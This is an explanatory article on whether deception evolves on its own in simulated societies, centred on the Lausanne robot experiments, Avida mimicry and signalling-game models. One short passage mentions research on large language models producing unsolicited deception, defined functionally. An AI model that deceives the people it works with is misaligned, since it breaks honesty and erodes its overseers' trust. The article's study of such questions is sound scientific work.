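# Whether malicious deception evolves on its own in simulated societies

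## What it means for deception to evolve in a simulation

An evolutionary simulation is a computer program in which agents interact, earn payoffs and reproduce, with the more successful agents leaving more copies. Biologists, economists and philosophers use such programs to study how fighting, cooperation and communication can arise without any agent planning them. The same programs can be used to study deception, since an agent that can inform its neighbours can usually misinform them too, and may do better by doing so. Whether selection produces deception that nobody put into the program is a separate question from whether deception, once present, spreads and persists. Most of the mathematical work is about persistence, but it is easily mistaken for an answer about origins as well.

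### Deception without intent

In ordinary speech, deception is deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Without "intentionally", the definition would include honest mistakes. For example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers say Steffi has deceived Paul, but many reserve the word for deliberate acts and say she has only misled him.

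This definition fits animals badly. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males they attract. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) point out in *Deception* that the firefly clearly deceives but surely has no intentions about what the male should believe. Biologists therefore define deception by its effects. On this functional definition, deception is behaviour that leads another agent to act on a false indication, to the benefit of the agent producing it, whether or not the producer intends anything.

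The clause about benefit is there to separate deception from error. A capuchin monkey that calls the alarm because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misinforms its group, and nobody would call that deceit. The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the idea exact. A signal m carries information about a state of the world q equal to

log₂( P(q given m) / P(q) ).

Suppose food is nearby a quarter of the time, but half of the time when a light is on. The light then carries log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit about food. If the light is on when there is no food, it is misinformation because it raises the probability of something untrue. Skyrms counts misinformation as deception if the sender systematically earns more, and the receiver systematically earns less, than they would if the receiver knew the true state and responded in its own best interest.

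The information test has a known problem. If every member of a population uses one signal for two situations, each use raises the probability of the situation that does not hold, even though receivers have long since learned that the signal can mean either. Artiga and Paternotte prefer a historical test, which counts a trait as deceptive if it exists because it misinforms. Biologists in the field can seldom check that history, but in a simulation all of it is on record. The experimenter can also rerun the population without the signal to see who gains and who loses.

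The robots in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) show how little an agent needs in order to deceive in this sense. Each robot has ten inputs: one for food, one for poison, and eight for the red and blue light in the four quarters of its field of view. It has three outputs, two for its tracks and one for a blue lamp. Every input connects directly to every output, which makes 30 connection weights, and the lamp turns on whenever the weighted sum of the inputs is positive. The only other part of the controller is a fading trace of the last contact with food or poison. Such a robot cannot represent another robot, let alone another robot's beliefs, so it cannot intend to produce a false one. But it satisfies the functional definition if its lamp lights up away from the food and draws competitors there, and this behavior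 evolved in some colonies.

Researchers on language models have borrowed the functional definition for much the same reason. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts it from animal behaviour because nobody has settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to such models. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) likewise requires only that a system's outputs lead a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. A finding that deception evolved in this sense therefore doesn't show that anything intended to deceive.

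Selection can produce deception without anyone planning it. Many birds drag a wing as if it were broken, which lures predators away from the nest. *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution* (de Framond, Brumm and colleagues, 2022) reports the display in 285 species from 52 families, spread so widely over the family tree of birds that it probably evolved several times. Birds may have some idea of what they are doing, so orchids are a clearer example. According to *Colors for Resources*, a review of their visual displays, 46% of orchids are deceptive, meaning they attract pollinators without rewarding them.

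### When deception is malicious

Malice, too, can be defined by payoffs, so that the term applies to agents without minds. Malicious deception is deception that harms the deceived. It is selfish if the deceiver gains by it and spiteful if the deceiver also loses. (Deception can also leave the deceived better off, as white lies do.) Spiteful deception does not fit easily under a definition that includes the deceiver's benefit, which is partly why Artiga and Paternotte drop that clause. They found no real instance of it in animals and instead imagined ants that mark their own queen with an intruder's scent, so that the other workers kill her. Spite is best treated as a limiting case, in which the behaviour persists because it misleads, even though it harms the individual deceiver.

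Hamilton's rule, from biology, explains this rarity. Under the rule, selection favours a social behaviour when −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient and R is their relatedness, the degree to which they share genes. Relatedness usually runs from 0 for unrelated agents to 1 for clones. Spite has a positive C and a negative B, so the sum can be positive only if R is negative. If a deceiver loses 1 unit and its victim loses 10, R must be below −0.1 for selection to favour the deception. A negative R means that the victim is less similar to the actor than the bystanders who profit from the victim's loss. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, conclude that spite can evolve only where actors can aim their harm at the less related.

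Seemingly indiscriminate spite is selfish on their analysis, because harming a rival reduces competition and some of the benefit returns to the one who did the harm. In a well-mixed population of N individuals, that share is 1/N, so it shrinks as the population grows. This matters especially in simulations, which often fix the population size, so that every place one agent loses in the next generation goes to another. An agent may spend energy misleading its neighbours, gain nothing visible from the encounter, and still leave more descendants because the neighbours did worse. Telling selfish deception from spiteful deception therefore requires counting surviving descendants, since the points scored in a single encounter can be misleading.

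### How a population evolves in a program

The program creates a population of agents, each with a strategy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The agents interact and receive payoffs. The program then fills the next generation with copies of the agents, favouring those with higher payoffs, and makes small random changes, called mutations, to some of the copies. The cycle then repeats. In the robot experiments with selection on individuals, Floreano and colleagues ran 500 generations of 1,000 robots. In each generation, they kept the best 200, recombined some of their genomes, and flipped each of the 240 bits in a new genome with a probability of one in a hundred, or 2.4 bits per genome on average.

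Simulated evolution is a crude procedure, but it can still surprise the people who set it up. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, records many results that the experimenters had not foreseen, some of which exposed hidden bugs in their code. Because such surprises are possible, it is worth using a simulation to test whether deception evolves on its own.

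Strategies can also evolve without genes, through social learning, in which agents stay alive and copy the strategies of others who earn more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a simple version. Each agent picks another at random, compares their last payoffs and, if the other did better, switches to its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag proved in 1998 that a population following this rule changes in the same way as one under the standard equation for natural selection, so a result about one often carries over to the other. One weakness of imitation is that a strategy may be earning well only because of who else is around, and lose its advantage by the time many agents have copied it.

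The standard equation is the replicator equation. Write x for the share of the population using some strategy, f for the average payoff of that strategy, and f̄ for the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x (f − f̄).

A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average and less common when it earns less. How fast this happens depends on the size of the gap and on how many agents already use the strategy.

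The Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973, makes a convenient example. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is hurt or the other backs down, and a Dove retreats from any fight. Two Hawks are equally likely to win the resource or to suffer an injury costing C, and two Doves share. Take V = 4 and C = 10. The payoffs, counted as additions to or subtractions from a basic level of reproductive success, are then:

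| | Meeting a Hawk | Meeting a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk earns | −3 | 4 |
| A Dove earns | 0 | 2 |

If a share p of the population are Hawks and meetings are random, a Hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average and a Dove earns 2 − 2p. At p = 0.1, Hawks earn 3.3 on average and Doves earn 1.8. The population average is 1.95, so the share of Hawks grows at a rate of 0.1 × (3.3 − 1.95) = 0.135. At p = 0.7, Hawks mostly meet each other and earn −0.9, Doves earn 0.6, and the share of Hawks falls. The two payoffs are equal at p = V/C = 0.4, and any population that starts with both types ends up at that share.

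Stability can also be put as a condition on strategies, without following the population through time. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. Write π(a | b) for what strategy a earns against strategy b. A strategy σ is an ESS if, for every alternative μ, one of two things holds:

- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so that the newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
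- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so that the newcomer does equally well against the residents, but the residents do better against the newcomer than it does against itself.

Always playing Dove fails the test because a Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the Doves earn 2. Always playing Hawk also fails because a Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −3. Playing Hawk with probability 0.4 passes. Every alternative earns exactly 1.2 against this strategy, so the result depends on the second condition. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q, the resident's advantage is 5(q − 0.4)², which is positive for every q other than 0.4. The same 40% appeared in the replicator equation as the share of Hawks in the population, but here it is the probability that each individual plays Hawk.

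Negative frequency dependence maintains the mixture, because each strategy does worse as it becomes more common. A Hawk's advantage over a Dove is 2 − 5p, which falls as the share of Hawks, p, rises. Deceivers are often in the same position. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a review of why distinct types coexist within a species, gives the example of harmless prey that resemble poisonous prey. The resemblance protects the mimics less as they become more common, because it works only while predators mostly meet the poisonous kind. Not every game has negative frequency dependence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so defectors keep their advantage at every frequency and cooperators decline towards extinction under the replicator equation.

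### Supplied and evolved strategies

Under the replicator equation, a strategy that is absent at the start stays absent, because dx/dt is zero whenever x, the strategy's share of the population, is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a population made up wholly of cooperators goes on cooperating indefinitely, although a single defector would ruin it. Cooperation lasts in this case because there are no defectors for selection to favour, so its persistence is not evidence that it is secure.

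The same caution applies when deception is there from the start. In the sender-receiver game of *When Less is More* (2025), a sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies, and a receiver decides whether to believe the report. The sender gains when the receiver guesses wrong and is penalised when the receiver guesses right, and the receiver's incentives are the reverse. Lying is a supplied strategy, meaning that the modeller included it among the behaviours agents can choose. Researchers can use this kind of model to test whether liars spread, what proportion they reach and whether that proportion settles or cycles, but not whether lying would have arisen in a population that had never had it, because the option to lie was built in.

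Mutation does not create new strategies if it only moves an agent from one strategy on the list to another, though it can bring back extinct ones. More sophisticated learning rules let agents take up a strategy that nobody around them is using, but they don't create new strategies either, because the agents have to know the whole set in advance.

An evolved strategy, by contrast, arises through mutation and selection without anyone programming it in. Each robot's genome had 240 bits, which allows 2²⁴⁰ (about 1.8 × 10⁷²) different genomes, none of them labeled deceptive in advance. Floreano and colleagues started with random genomes and could identify deception only after observing where the robots turned on their lamps and how other robots responded.

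The line is not perfectly sharp, since somebody built the lamp and gave the robots a camera that sees blue. Signalling games in which a sender's strategy may be any assignment of signals to situations fall in between. With two situations and two signals there are only four strategies, so a modeller can quickly see which of them might mislead, but with three of each there are 27. A workable test is whether the modeller could have pointed to the deceptive strategy before running the program. That is easy in the coin-toss game but hopeless when there are 2²⁴⁰ genomes.

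Supplying the strategies is still reasonable because it allows exact answers about stability, while an experiment with evolving robots gives only approximate answers for one particular arena. But supporting the claim that malicious deception evolves on its own requires an experiment with three features that a list of strategies does not guarantee.

1. Heritable variation. Agents must differ in ways that their copies inherit, and the possible differences must be wide enough to include misleading behaviour that nobody specified.
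2. Selection on individual success. If the program rewards whole groups, an agent that gains at the expense of its groupmates has gained nothing that counts. Much the same is true if the groupmates are its clones, because the genes behind the deception sit in the victims too.
3. A channel on which agents can mislead. One agent must be able to produce something that others perceive and have some reason to act on.

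A channel for deception is hard to provide because receivers that ignore it can't be fooled, and those that attend to it must have benefited from doing so at some point. Honest signals can provide that benefit, a signal being behaviour that selection has shaped because of its effect on those who perceive it. So can cues, which are information that agents give away as a by-product of what they do. For example, a crowd of feeding animals reveals where food is. Once others have evolved to follow a cue, selection can begin to act on the agents that give it off, so deception may appear in a population that never had honest signals.

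## Robots that evolved misleading signals nobody had programmed

Floreano and colleagues produced the clearest case of deception that nobody programmed when they evolved foraging robots with blue lamps from random genomes. They varied whether colony mates were clones or unrelated, and whether robots reproduced based on their own score or their colony's. Misleading signals appeared under only one of the four combinations, so the experiment also provides evidence about the conditions under which deception evolves.

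### The foraging task

Each trial put ten robots in a square arena three metres across for one minute, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red and looked the same from a distance. A robot could tell them apart only by driving over the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. The controller ran 20 times a second, and in each cycle a robot gained a point if it was on the food disc and lost a point if it was on the poison disc. Each colony went through ten trials of 1,200 cycles per generation.

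Lighting the lamp carried no direct penalty, but it could draw other robots to the food. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

Under individual selection, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots became parents, whichever colony they came from. Under colony selection, the parents were all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies. The researchers then formed each new colony from either ten clones (relatedness 1) or ten unrelated robots (relatedness 0). They ran each of the four combinations 20 times from new random genomes, and repeated the experiment with the lamps disabled to measure how the lamps affected performance.

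Even without lamps, the robots evolved to find food quickly, and more than half reached it within 30 seconds. Mitri's doctoral thesis on these experiments, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), reports that working lamps improved performance by 7.1% to 16.7% in three of the four treatments. In the fourth, with unrelated robots under individual selection, working lamps reduced performance by 4.7%.

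### Honest signals and misleading ones

Two honest signalling systems evolved among clones under colony selection. In 12 of the 20 populations, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Calling others to food worked better than warning them of poison. On a scale where 1 means spending the whole trial at the food, the populations that called averaged 0.43 and those that warned averaged 0.33. A feeding robot can keep its lamp on for as long as it feeds, and its blue light stays visible when the crowd hides the red glow behind it. Yet no population switched from warning to calling in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would no longer have matched the rest of its population.

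As the warners show, whether lighting up near poison is deceptive depends on what other robots do when they see the light, so Floreano and colleagues measured signals and responses separately. The signalling score was the share of time a robot was lit at the food minus the share at the poison. For the response score, they placed each robot half a metre from a stationary lit robot and checked after ten time steps whether it had moved closer or further away. In the three treatments where lamps helped, the two scores were positively correlated across populations, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.81.

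When unrelated robots evolved under individual selection, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 populations, but in 17 of them they still tended to approach blue light. Robots that followed the light were often heading for the wrong place, and the colonies did worse than colonies without lamps.

Either high relatedness or colony selection was enough to prevent misleading signals, since a robot then had little to gain from misleading its colony mates. Together, they produced stronger signals than either did alone, at least where robots warned of poison. Clones under colony selection lit up 82.3% of the time that they detected poison, compared with 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection.

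### How a cue became worth exploiting

Floreano and colleagues suggested that robots approached blue light, even though it mostly shone away from food, because the attraction had evolved before the misleading signals. In the early generations the lamps flashed at random, but robots that had found the food stayed there, so more of the flashing came from near it. Robots that happened to approach blue light therefore found food sooner and left more descendants. Once the attraction had spread, a robot could gain by keeping its lamp off near the food, and perhaps by lighting it elsewhere.

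Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested the beginning of this sequence by making the robots' lamps flash at random, with a probability of one half at every time step. The robots could evolve how they moved but not when they lit up, so the light was purely a cue. Within three generations blue light was denser near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the robots reliably approached it.

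To track how much the light revealed, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by the amount of blue light. Write p₁ for the share of time that the food lay in the brightest quarter, p₂ for the second brightest, and so on. The uncertainty about the food's direction is then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄),

and the information in the light is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4.

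I is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any of the ranked quarters and 1 when it is always in the same one.

When the researchers let the lamps evolve too, information (I) peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. If the three dimmer quarters were equally likely to hold the food, this means the food was in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Robots then crowded around the food, and selection began to favour those that kept their lamps off there. Information fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, the robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

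But the information never fell to zero, and the robots never completely stopped approaching the light. Their average response from generation 36 to the end was 0.06 on a scale from −1 (always avoiding the light) to 1 (always approaching it), compared with about 0.2 when the lamps flashed at random.

According to the researchers, robots gain less from concealing the food as more of them conceal it. Suppose that lighting up at the food draws an extra competitor with probability a, and that the competitor reduces the feeding robot's score by c points. Lighting up then loses the robot ac points on average. When most robots follow blue light, a is large and selection against lighting up is strong. As more robots go dark at the food, following the light becomes less useful, so fewer robots follow it, and both a and the average loss fall. Mutation keeps producing robots that light up at the food,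 and the amount of information the light carries settles at the level where selection removes these robots as fast as mutation adds them.

The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but not strong. Selection against light near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. The robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time, down from 12%, as the explanation predicts. But the information their light provided did not fall, because with fewer harmful mutations the robots became better foragers and more of them gathered at the food.

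A crowd of feeding robots can reveal where the food is even when each robot is seldom lit. Suppose five robots are feeding, each lit 12% of the time, while four others are spread evenly around a tenth robot and are each lit half the time. The tenth robot sees an average of 0.5 lit lamps in each quarter of its view, plus another 0.6 in the quarter that contains the food. That quarter is therefore about twice as bright as the others.

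Weak selection also left a lot of variation among the robots. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, and slightly more than a third were at least twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

### Concealment or deception?

A robot deceives others, in the functional sense, when it lights up away from the food and draws them there. Turning its lamp off at the food is only concealment, because a dark lamp gives no false indication. The unrelated robots did turn off their lamps at the food. It is harder to show that their light elsewhere evolved as a lure, since it might just be left over from the random flashing of the first generations.

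The details of the 2009 experiment suggest that the light away from the food was left over from the robots' initial behaviour and had not evolved as a lure. The lamps started out lit about half the time everywhere, and selection reduced the overall rate of lighting up, most of all near the food. A lure should have become more common away from the food. The robots also did not evolve to avoid the light, as one would expect if following it usually led them astray. The index I can't settle the question, because it would also be high if the food always lay in the darkest quarter. Mitri concluded that the "robots did not evolve to deceive each other" and were suppressing information instead. The 2007 paper had called the behaviour of the unrelated robots a "deceptive signaling strategy", but Mitri's thesis says more cautiously that the result of the same experiment "looks like a deceptive communication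 system".

Still, concealment alone can't explain why the colonies did worse with lamps than without. If every robot hid the food perfectly, the lamps would give the others no information, and the colony should do about as well as one with no lamps. For the colony to do worse, at least some robots must respond to the light in ways that harm them. Mitri traced the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light. They scored 0.01 on average, while the best-performing kind of robot scored 0.29. But such a small group can lower the average by only about 2.3%, which is half of the observed loss. The group also included both robots that rush towards every blue light, which are easy to lead astray, and robots that flee every blue light, which may just be keeping away from a crowd at the food.

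Mitri, Floreano and Keller later found the same kind of harm in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, using a different control, robots that could not see blue light. Unrelated robots that could see it performed worse than the blind ones, and their light was a less reliable guide to the food. The researchers' explanation is that the blind robots' lamps gave away the food's location, and that selection removed this information once robots could see the lamps. This explains the difference in reliability but not the difference in performance, because blind robots could not have used the information anyway. Among the 30 populations of unrelated robots, those that lit up more tended to perform worse (r = −0.49), while among the 30 populations of clones, those that lit up more performed much better (r = 0.88).

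Mitri's thesis distinguishes unreliable signals from deceptive ones. A signal is unreliable if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than the original cue would, and deceptive if it evolved because it leaves them worse off than no signal at all. The unrelated robots clearly meet the first standard. They also did worse than robots that had no lamps or couldn't see them, which is the kind of harm the second standard requires. But there is no evidence that the light away from the food evolved because of that harm. Mitri and colleagues measured how selection acted on lighting up near the food, but the decisive comparison would be between robots that light up away from the food and robots that stay dark there. If the robots that light up leave more descendants because others follow them, that would show that the light evolved as a lure.

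It is therefore well established that the robots evolved concealment without being instructed to conceal. They also came to emit misleading light, which probably harmed some of the robots that followed it but may have been a by-product.

Popular accounts have blurred the difference between concealment and deception. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, accurately described the robots in the 2009 experiment as becoming secretive, but called this deception in both the headline and the text. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* goes further, reporting that once some robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competitors evolved to signal blue at the poison instead. This makes the light sound like a trap aimed at other robots, but the published measurements show that robots lit up less at the food than at the poison. The same collection describes a purer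 example of concealment, in which some robots kept their lamps on after finding food but drove behind it, where the others could not see them. This example is known only from a personal communication.

### Relatedness between the extremes

The first experiment compared only clones with unrelated robots. The later one had five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each, all under individual selection. Colonies now had eight robots, and six could feed at once. The researchers defined relatedness as the chance that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender, and set it by mixing clones in different proportions. For example, a colony might contain three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third. Each of the first six robots then has two clones among its seven colony mates, and each of the last two has one, so the average is

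(6 × 2/7 + 2 × 1/7) / 8 = 0.25.

The other levels were 0, 0.54, 0.75 and 1.

As relatedness rose, signals became more reliable (r = 0.58) and the robots performed better (r = 0.64). More closely related robots lit up more often near the food and less often elsewhere. Among robots blind to blue light, relatedness did not significantly affect performance, so its effect in the normal colonies must have come through the signals.

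Hamilton's rule predicts this pattern. A robot that lights up at the food risks being pushed away, which is a cost C, and gives its colony mates a benefit B. Selection favors lighting up only if −C + RB is positive, where R is relatedness. When R is 0, only −C remains, so selection opposes lighting up however much it helps others. As relatedness rises, the benefit counts for more. Colonies of clones, with a relatedness of 1, performed no better than colonies with a relatedness of 0.75.

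Relatedness has similar effects on behaviour that involves no signals. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that altruism in simulated foraging robots depended on relatedness and on the costs and benefits of helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots foraged in pairs. In all ten runs with unrelated partners, they evolved to forage efficiently and hardly ever helped each other. By the end they helped even less than they would have by accident with an invisible partner, which means they were actively avoiding helping. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often. Robots that go dark at the food similarly withhold a benefit from unrelated competitors.

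### Simulations with honest signals, or none

A way to signal and a shortage of food are not enough to produce deception. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller gave each robot in colonies of 20 clones a blue light and a green light. The robots could detect the food only when they were on top of it, and at most 14 could fit there. After 1,000 generations, all 20 populations used one colour to mark the food and showed that colour elsewhere only about 6% of the time. In nine populations, the robots also used the second colour to mark places without food. Space was limited here too, but each robot competed for it with its own clones.

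Many earlier simulations, several of which Mitri reviews, gave the sender and the receiver a common interest from the start. In a simulation that Werner and Dyer published in 1991, immobile females that could see and mobile males that could not evolved signals that brought them together. Both gained from meeting, so lying had no benefit. In 1993 MacLennan and Burghardt obtained stable communication by rewarding both parties whenever information got across. Ackley and Littman in 1994 and Oliphant in 1996 removed the direct reward to the sender, and honest communication still evolved when offspring stayed near their parents. They credited this to relatedness, since neighbours were often kin. Di Paolo objected in 1999 that other effects of the spatial layout could explain it. Neither study had varied relatedness separately, as the later robot experiments did.

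Communication may also take a long time to appear. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes simulated robots on an island where, at first, sending a signal brings no reproductive benefit. In one run, after nearly five million time steps, the equations governing an example robot still did not use its neighbours' signals, so robots met and reproduced only by chance. Around that time, their signals began to vary with their latitude, and reproduction increased. Deception could not have evolved before then, because no robot responded to another robot's signals.

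The sequence from cue to false signal has also appeared in a very different system. *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) used Avida, a platform in which the organisms are small programs that copy themselves with mutations. At birth, half of the prey were poisonous, a quarter were safe to eat, and a quarter were also safe but could change their appearance. A predator that ate poisonous prey lost a set share of its stored food, and the researchers varied this share between treatments. Each population evolved for about 4,200 generations.

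When the poison destroyed more than 20% of a predator's store, predators almost always evolved to avoid prey that looked poisonous. When it destroyed 10% or 20%, the harmless prey changed their appearance but showed no clear preference for looking poisonous. At 30% or 40%, they clearly preferred to look poisonous. This disguise became useful once predators had evolved to avoid prey that looked poisonous. Similarly, blue light away from the food could attract robots only after they had begun to follow blue light.

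The mimics in Avida come closer than the robots to a deliberate lure, since they gained protection by displaying something false. But they are weaker evidence that deception can arise from nothing, because Lehmann and colleagues supplied the instruction for changing appearance. Although evolution had to insert that instruction into the genome and select the useful disguise, anyone reading the list of instructions could have identified the deceptive option in advance. The researchers also fixed the proportions of prey types at birth, so poisonous prey could never die out and leave the mimics with nothing to imitate.

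### What the experimenters built in

The experimenters did not program when the robots would light up, but they did create the conflict of interest by choosing a food source with too little room for the whole colony. Without crowding, a robot would gain very little from misleading a colony mate under individual selection, because the 200 parents are selected from 1,000 robots in 100 colonies, and one colony mate's lower score seldom decides whether another robot is selected. Mitri suggests a variation with several food patches, in which robots might do best to approach moderate amounts of light, as a sign of food that is not yet crowded. It is unclear whether concealment would still benefit robots in that setup.

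The starting point also matters. The first robots flashed constantly because their weights were random, and the flashing became a cue to the food's location as soon as they began to gather there. If the lamps had started dark, blue light would not have been a cue, and there would have been no attraction to exploit until mutation happened to turn some lamps on.

Other assumptions seem to matter less. In the relatedness experiment, Mitri and colleagues also ran a version in which robots lost 0.04 points for each time step their lamp was lit. Relatedness, reliability and performance were associated in much the same way, so the pattern does not depend on penalty-free signals. Real robots running the evolved genomes of the 2007 experiment also behaved as the simulated ones had, so the simulation is not wildly unrealistic. But all of the lamp experiments come from the same group of collaborators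 in Lausanne and share most of their design, so they are best read as variations on one experiment. Avida separately supports the step from cue to false signal.

The robots are simple enough to show that misleading signals can arise without planning, but they don't show what would happen among agents that can learn. A robot's weights stay fixed for life, and it sees only the amount of blue light in each quarter of its view, so it can't recognise a neighbour that has misled it before. Its descendants can evolve to respond less to blue light, but then they respond less to honest signals too.

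## How much lying a system of signals can carry

The robots in Lausanne evolved to respond less to blue light as it became a less reliable sign of food, but they never stopped responding altogether. A listener usually can't tell whether a particular signal is true, so it has to decide whether to act on signals of that kind, which can be worthwhile even when many are false. If too many are false, listeners do better to ignore them all, and lying no longer benefits the liar.

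### The listener's threshold

Suppose that a listener gains G by acting on a true signal, loses L by acting on a false one, and gets 0 by ignoring signals. If a share h of the signals are honest, acting on them earns hG − (1 − h)L on average. This is more than 0 when

h > L / (G + L).

Suppose a bird can fly towards other birds' food calls. If it gains 2 units by following a true call and loses 1 by following a false one, the threshold is 1/(2 + 1), so it should follow calls as long as more than a third of them are true. If a false call instead leads it into a fight in which it loses 8 units, the threshold rises to 8/(2 + 8), so more than four fifths of the calls must be true. With alarm calls, ignoring a true signal may be fatal while fleeing from a false one does little harm, so animals may do well to flee even if most alarms are false.

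The threshold applies to the share of signals that are true, and a few liars can produce many false ones. Suppose there is food to report a quarter of the time, honest birds call only then, and liars call all the time. If a share x of the birds are liars, the share of calls that are true is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75x). If the threshold is a third, listeners should keep responding until two thirds of the birds are liars, but if it is four fifths, they should stop once one bird in 12 is a liar.

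Lying is subject to negative frequency dependence, meaning that it becomes less beneficial to the liar as it becomes more common. A liar benefits only when others act on its signals, and each additional liar gives them less reason to do so. Deception in the functional sense requires someone to act on a false signal, so there would be none if everyone lied and everyone ignored the signals.

### Mimicry as a signalling game

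Harmless prey that look poisonous depend on the same threshold, with the predator as the listener. Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, distinguish this deceptive mimicry, called Batesian, from Müllerian mimicry, in which several poisonous species share one warning and the predator also benefits. In their model, a predator gets 1 − η for leaving an animal alone, where η is the small penalty for missing a meal. It gets a lower amount, r₁, for eating a poisonous animal and a higher amount, r₂, for eating a harmless one. The predator therefore gains G = 1 − η − r₁ by heeding a true warning and loses L = r₂ − 1 + η by heeding a false one. With illustrative values of η = 0.1, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 1.3, G is 0.5 and L is 0.4, so the predator should heed the warning while more than four ninths of the animals that display it are poisonous.

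Casey and colleagues let both prey and predators evolve. Prey inherited their markings, predators inherited the range of markings they avoided, and both traits mutated. At the start, the markings meant nothing. When all the prey were poisonous, a shared warning soon appeared and lasted. When all were harmless, they evolved towards whatever markings the predators avoided, and the predators kept changing which ones they avoided.

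When the model included both poisonous and harmless prey, the population cycled. Poisonous prey and predators established a warning signal, harmless prey copied it, and predators did worse. A mutant predator that ignored the warning then did better than the rest and multiplied, which made the markings meaningless again. The deceivers had no stable share of the population in this model because they repeatedly destroyed the signal they depended on. Their success also depended on how cautious predators were. Harmless prey could settle on a protective disguise when predators avoided a very wide range of markings, but not when they avoided only a narrow range.

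In the Avida experiment, the fixed proportions of prey made such a collapse unlikely. Even if every potential mimic had looked poisonous, two thirds of the newborn prey with that appearance would have been poisonous.

### Begging relatives

Listeners can keep responding to signals for longer if something limits the number of liars. The simplest limit is shared interest, since an animal has no reason to mislead another if both want the same outcome. Relatives share some interests but not all, and in 1991 John Maynard Smith devised a game to study this case. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, the English poet and soldier who is said to have given his water, when wounded, to a man who needed it more.

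In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a child knows whether it is needy or healthy, and its parent does not. The child can beg, at a cost c, or stay silent. The parent then decides whether to hand over some food. Before subtracting the cost of begging, their fitnesses are:

| | Parent gives the food | Parent keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Needy child | 1 | 1 − a |
| Healthy child | 1 | 1 − b |
| Parent | 1 − d | 1 |

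Food helps a needy child more than a healthy one, so a is greater than b. Parent and child have relatedness k, and each values the other's fitness at k times its own. The parent therefore gains ka − d by feeding a needy child and loses d − kb by feeding a healthy one. These amounts are G and L in the listener's threshold.

A healthy child gains b − kd from food. If this is negative, the child would rather leave the food with its parent, and begging stays honest even if it does the child no harm. If it is positive, the child is tempted to beg falsely. For example, let a = 0.8, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5. The parent gains 0.1 by feeding a needy child and loses 0.1 by feeding a healthy one, so it should feed children that beg if more than half of the begging is honest. A needy child gains 0.65 from food, but a healthy one still gains 0.25.

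The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals stay honest because the sender loses something by sending them, an idea known as the handicap principle. It works in this example if a child loses between 0.25 and 0.65 by begging, which is too much for a healthy child but worthwhile for a needy one. But even when a needy child loses only 0.25, its parent counts half of that, 0.125, as its own loss, which is more than the 0.1 it gains by feeding the right child. The parent would be better off if no child ever begged. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), Carl Bergstrom and colleagues found in 1997 that losses large enough to keep signals honest leave both sides worse off than if the signal had never evolved. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, say more cautiously that this holds in some cases.

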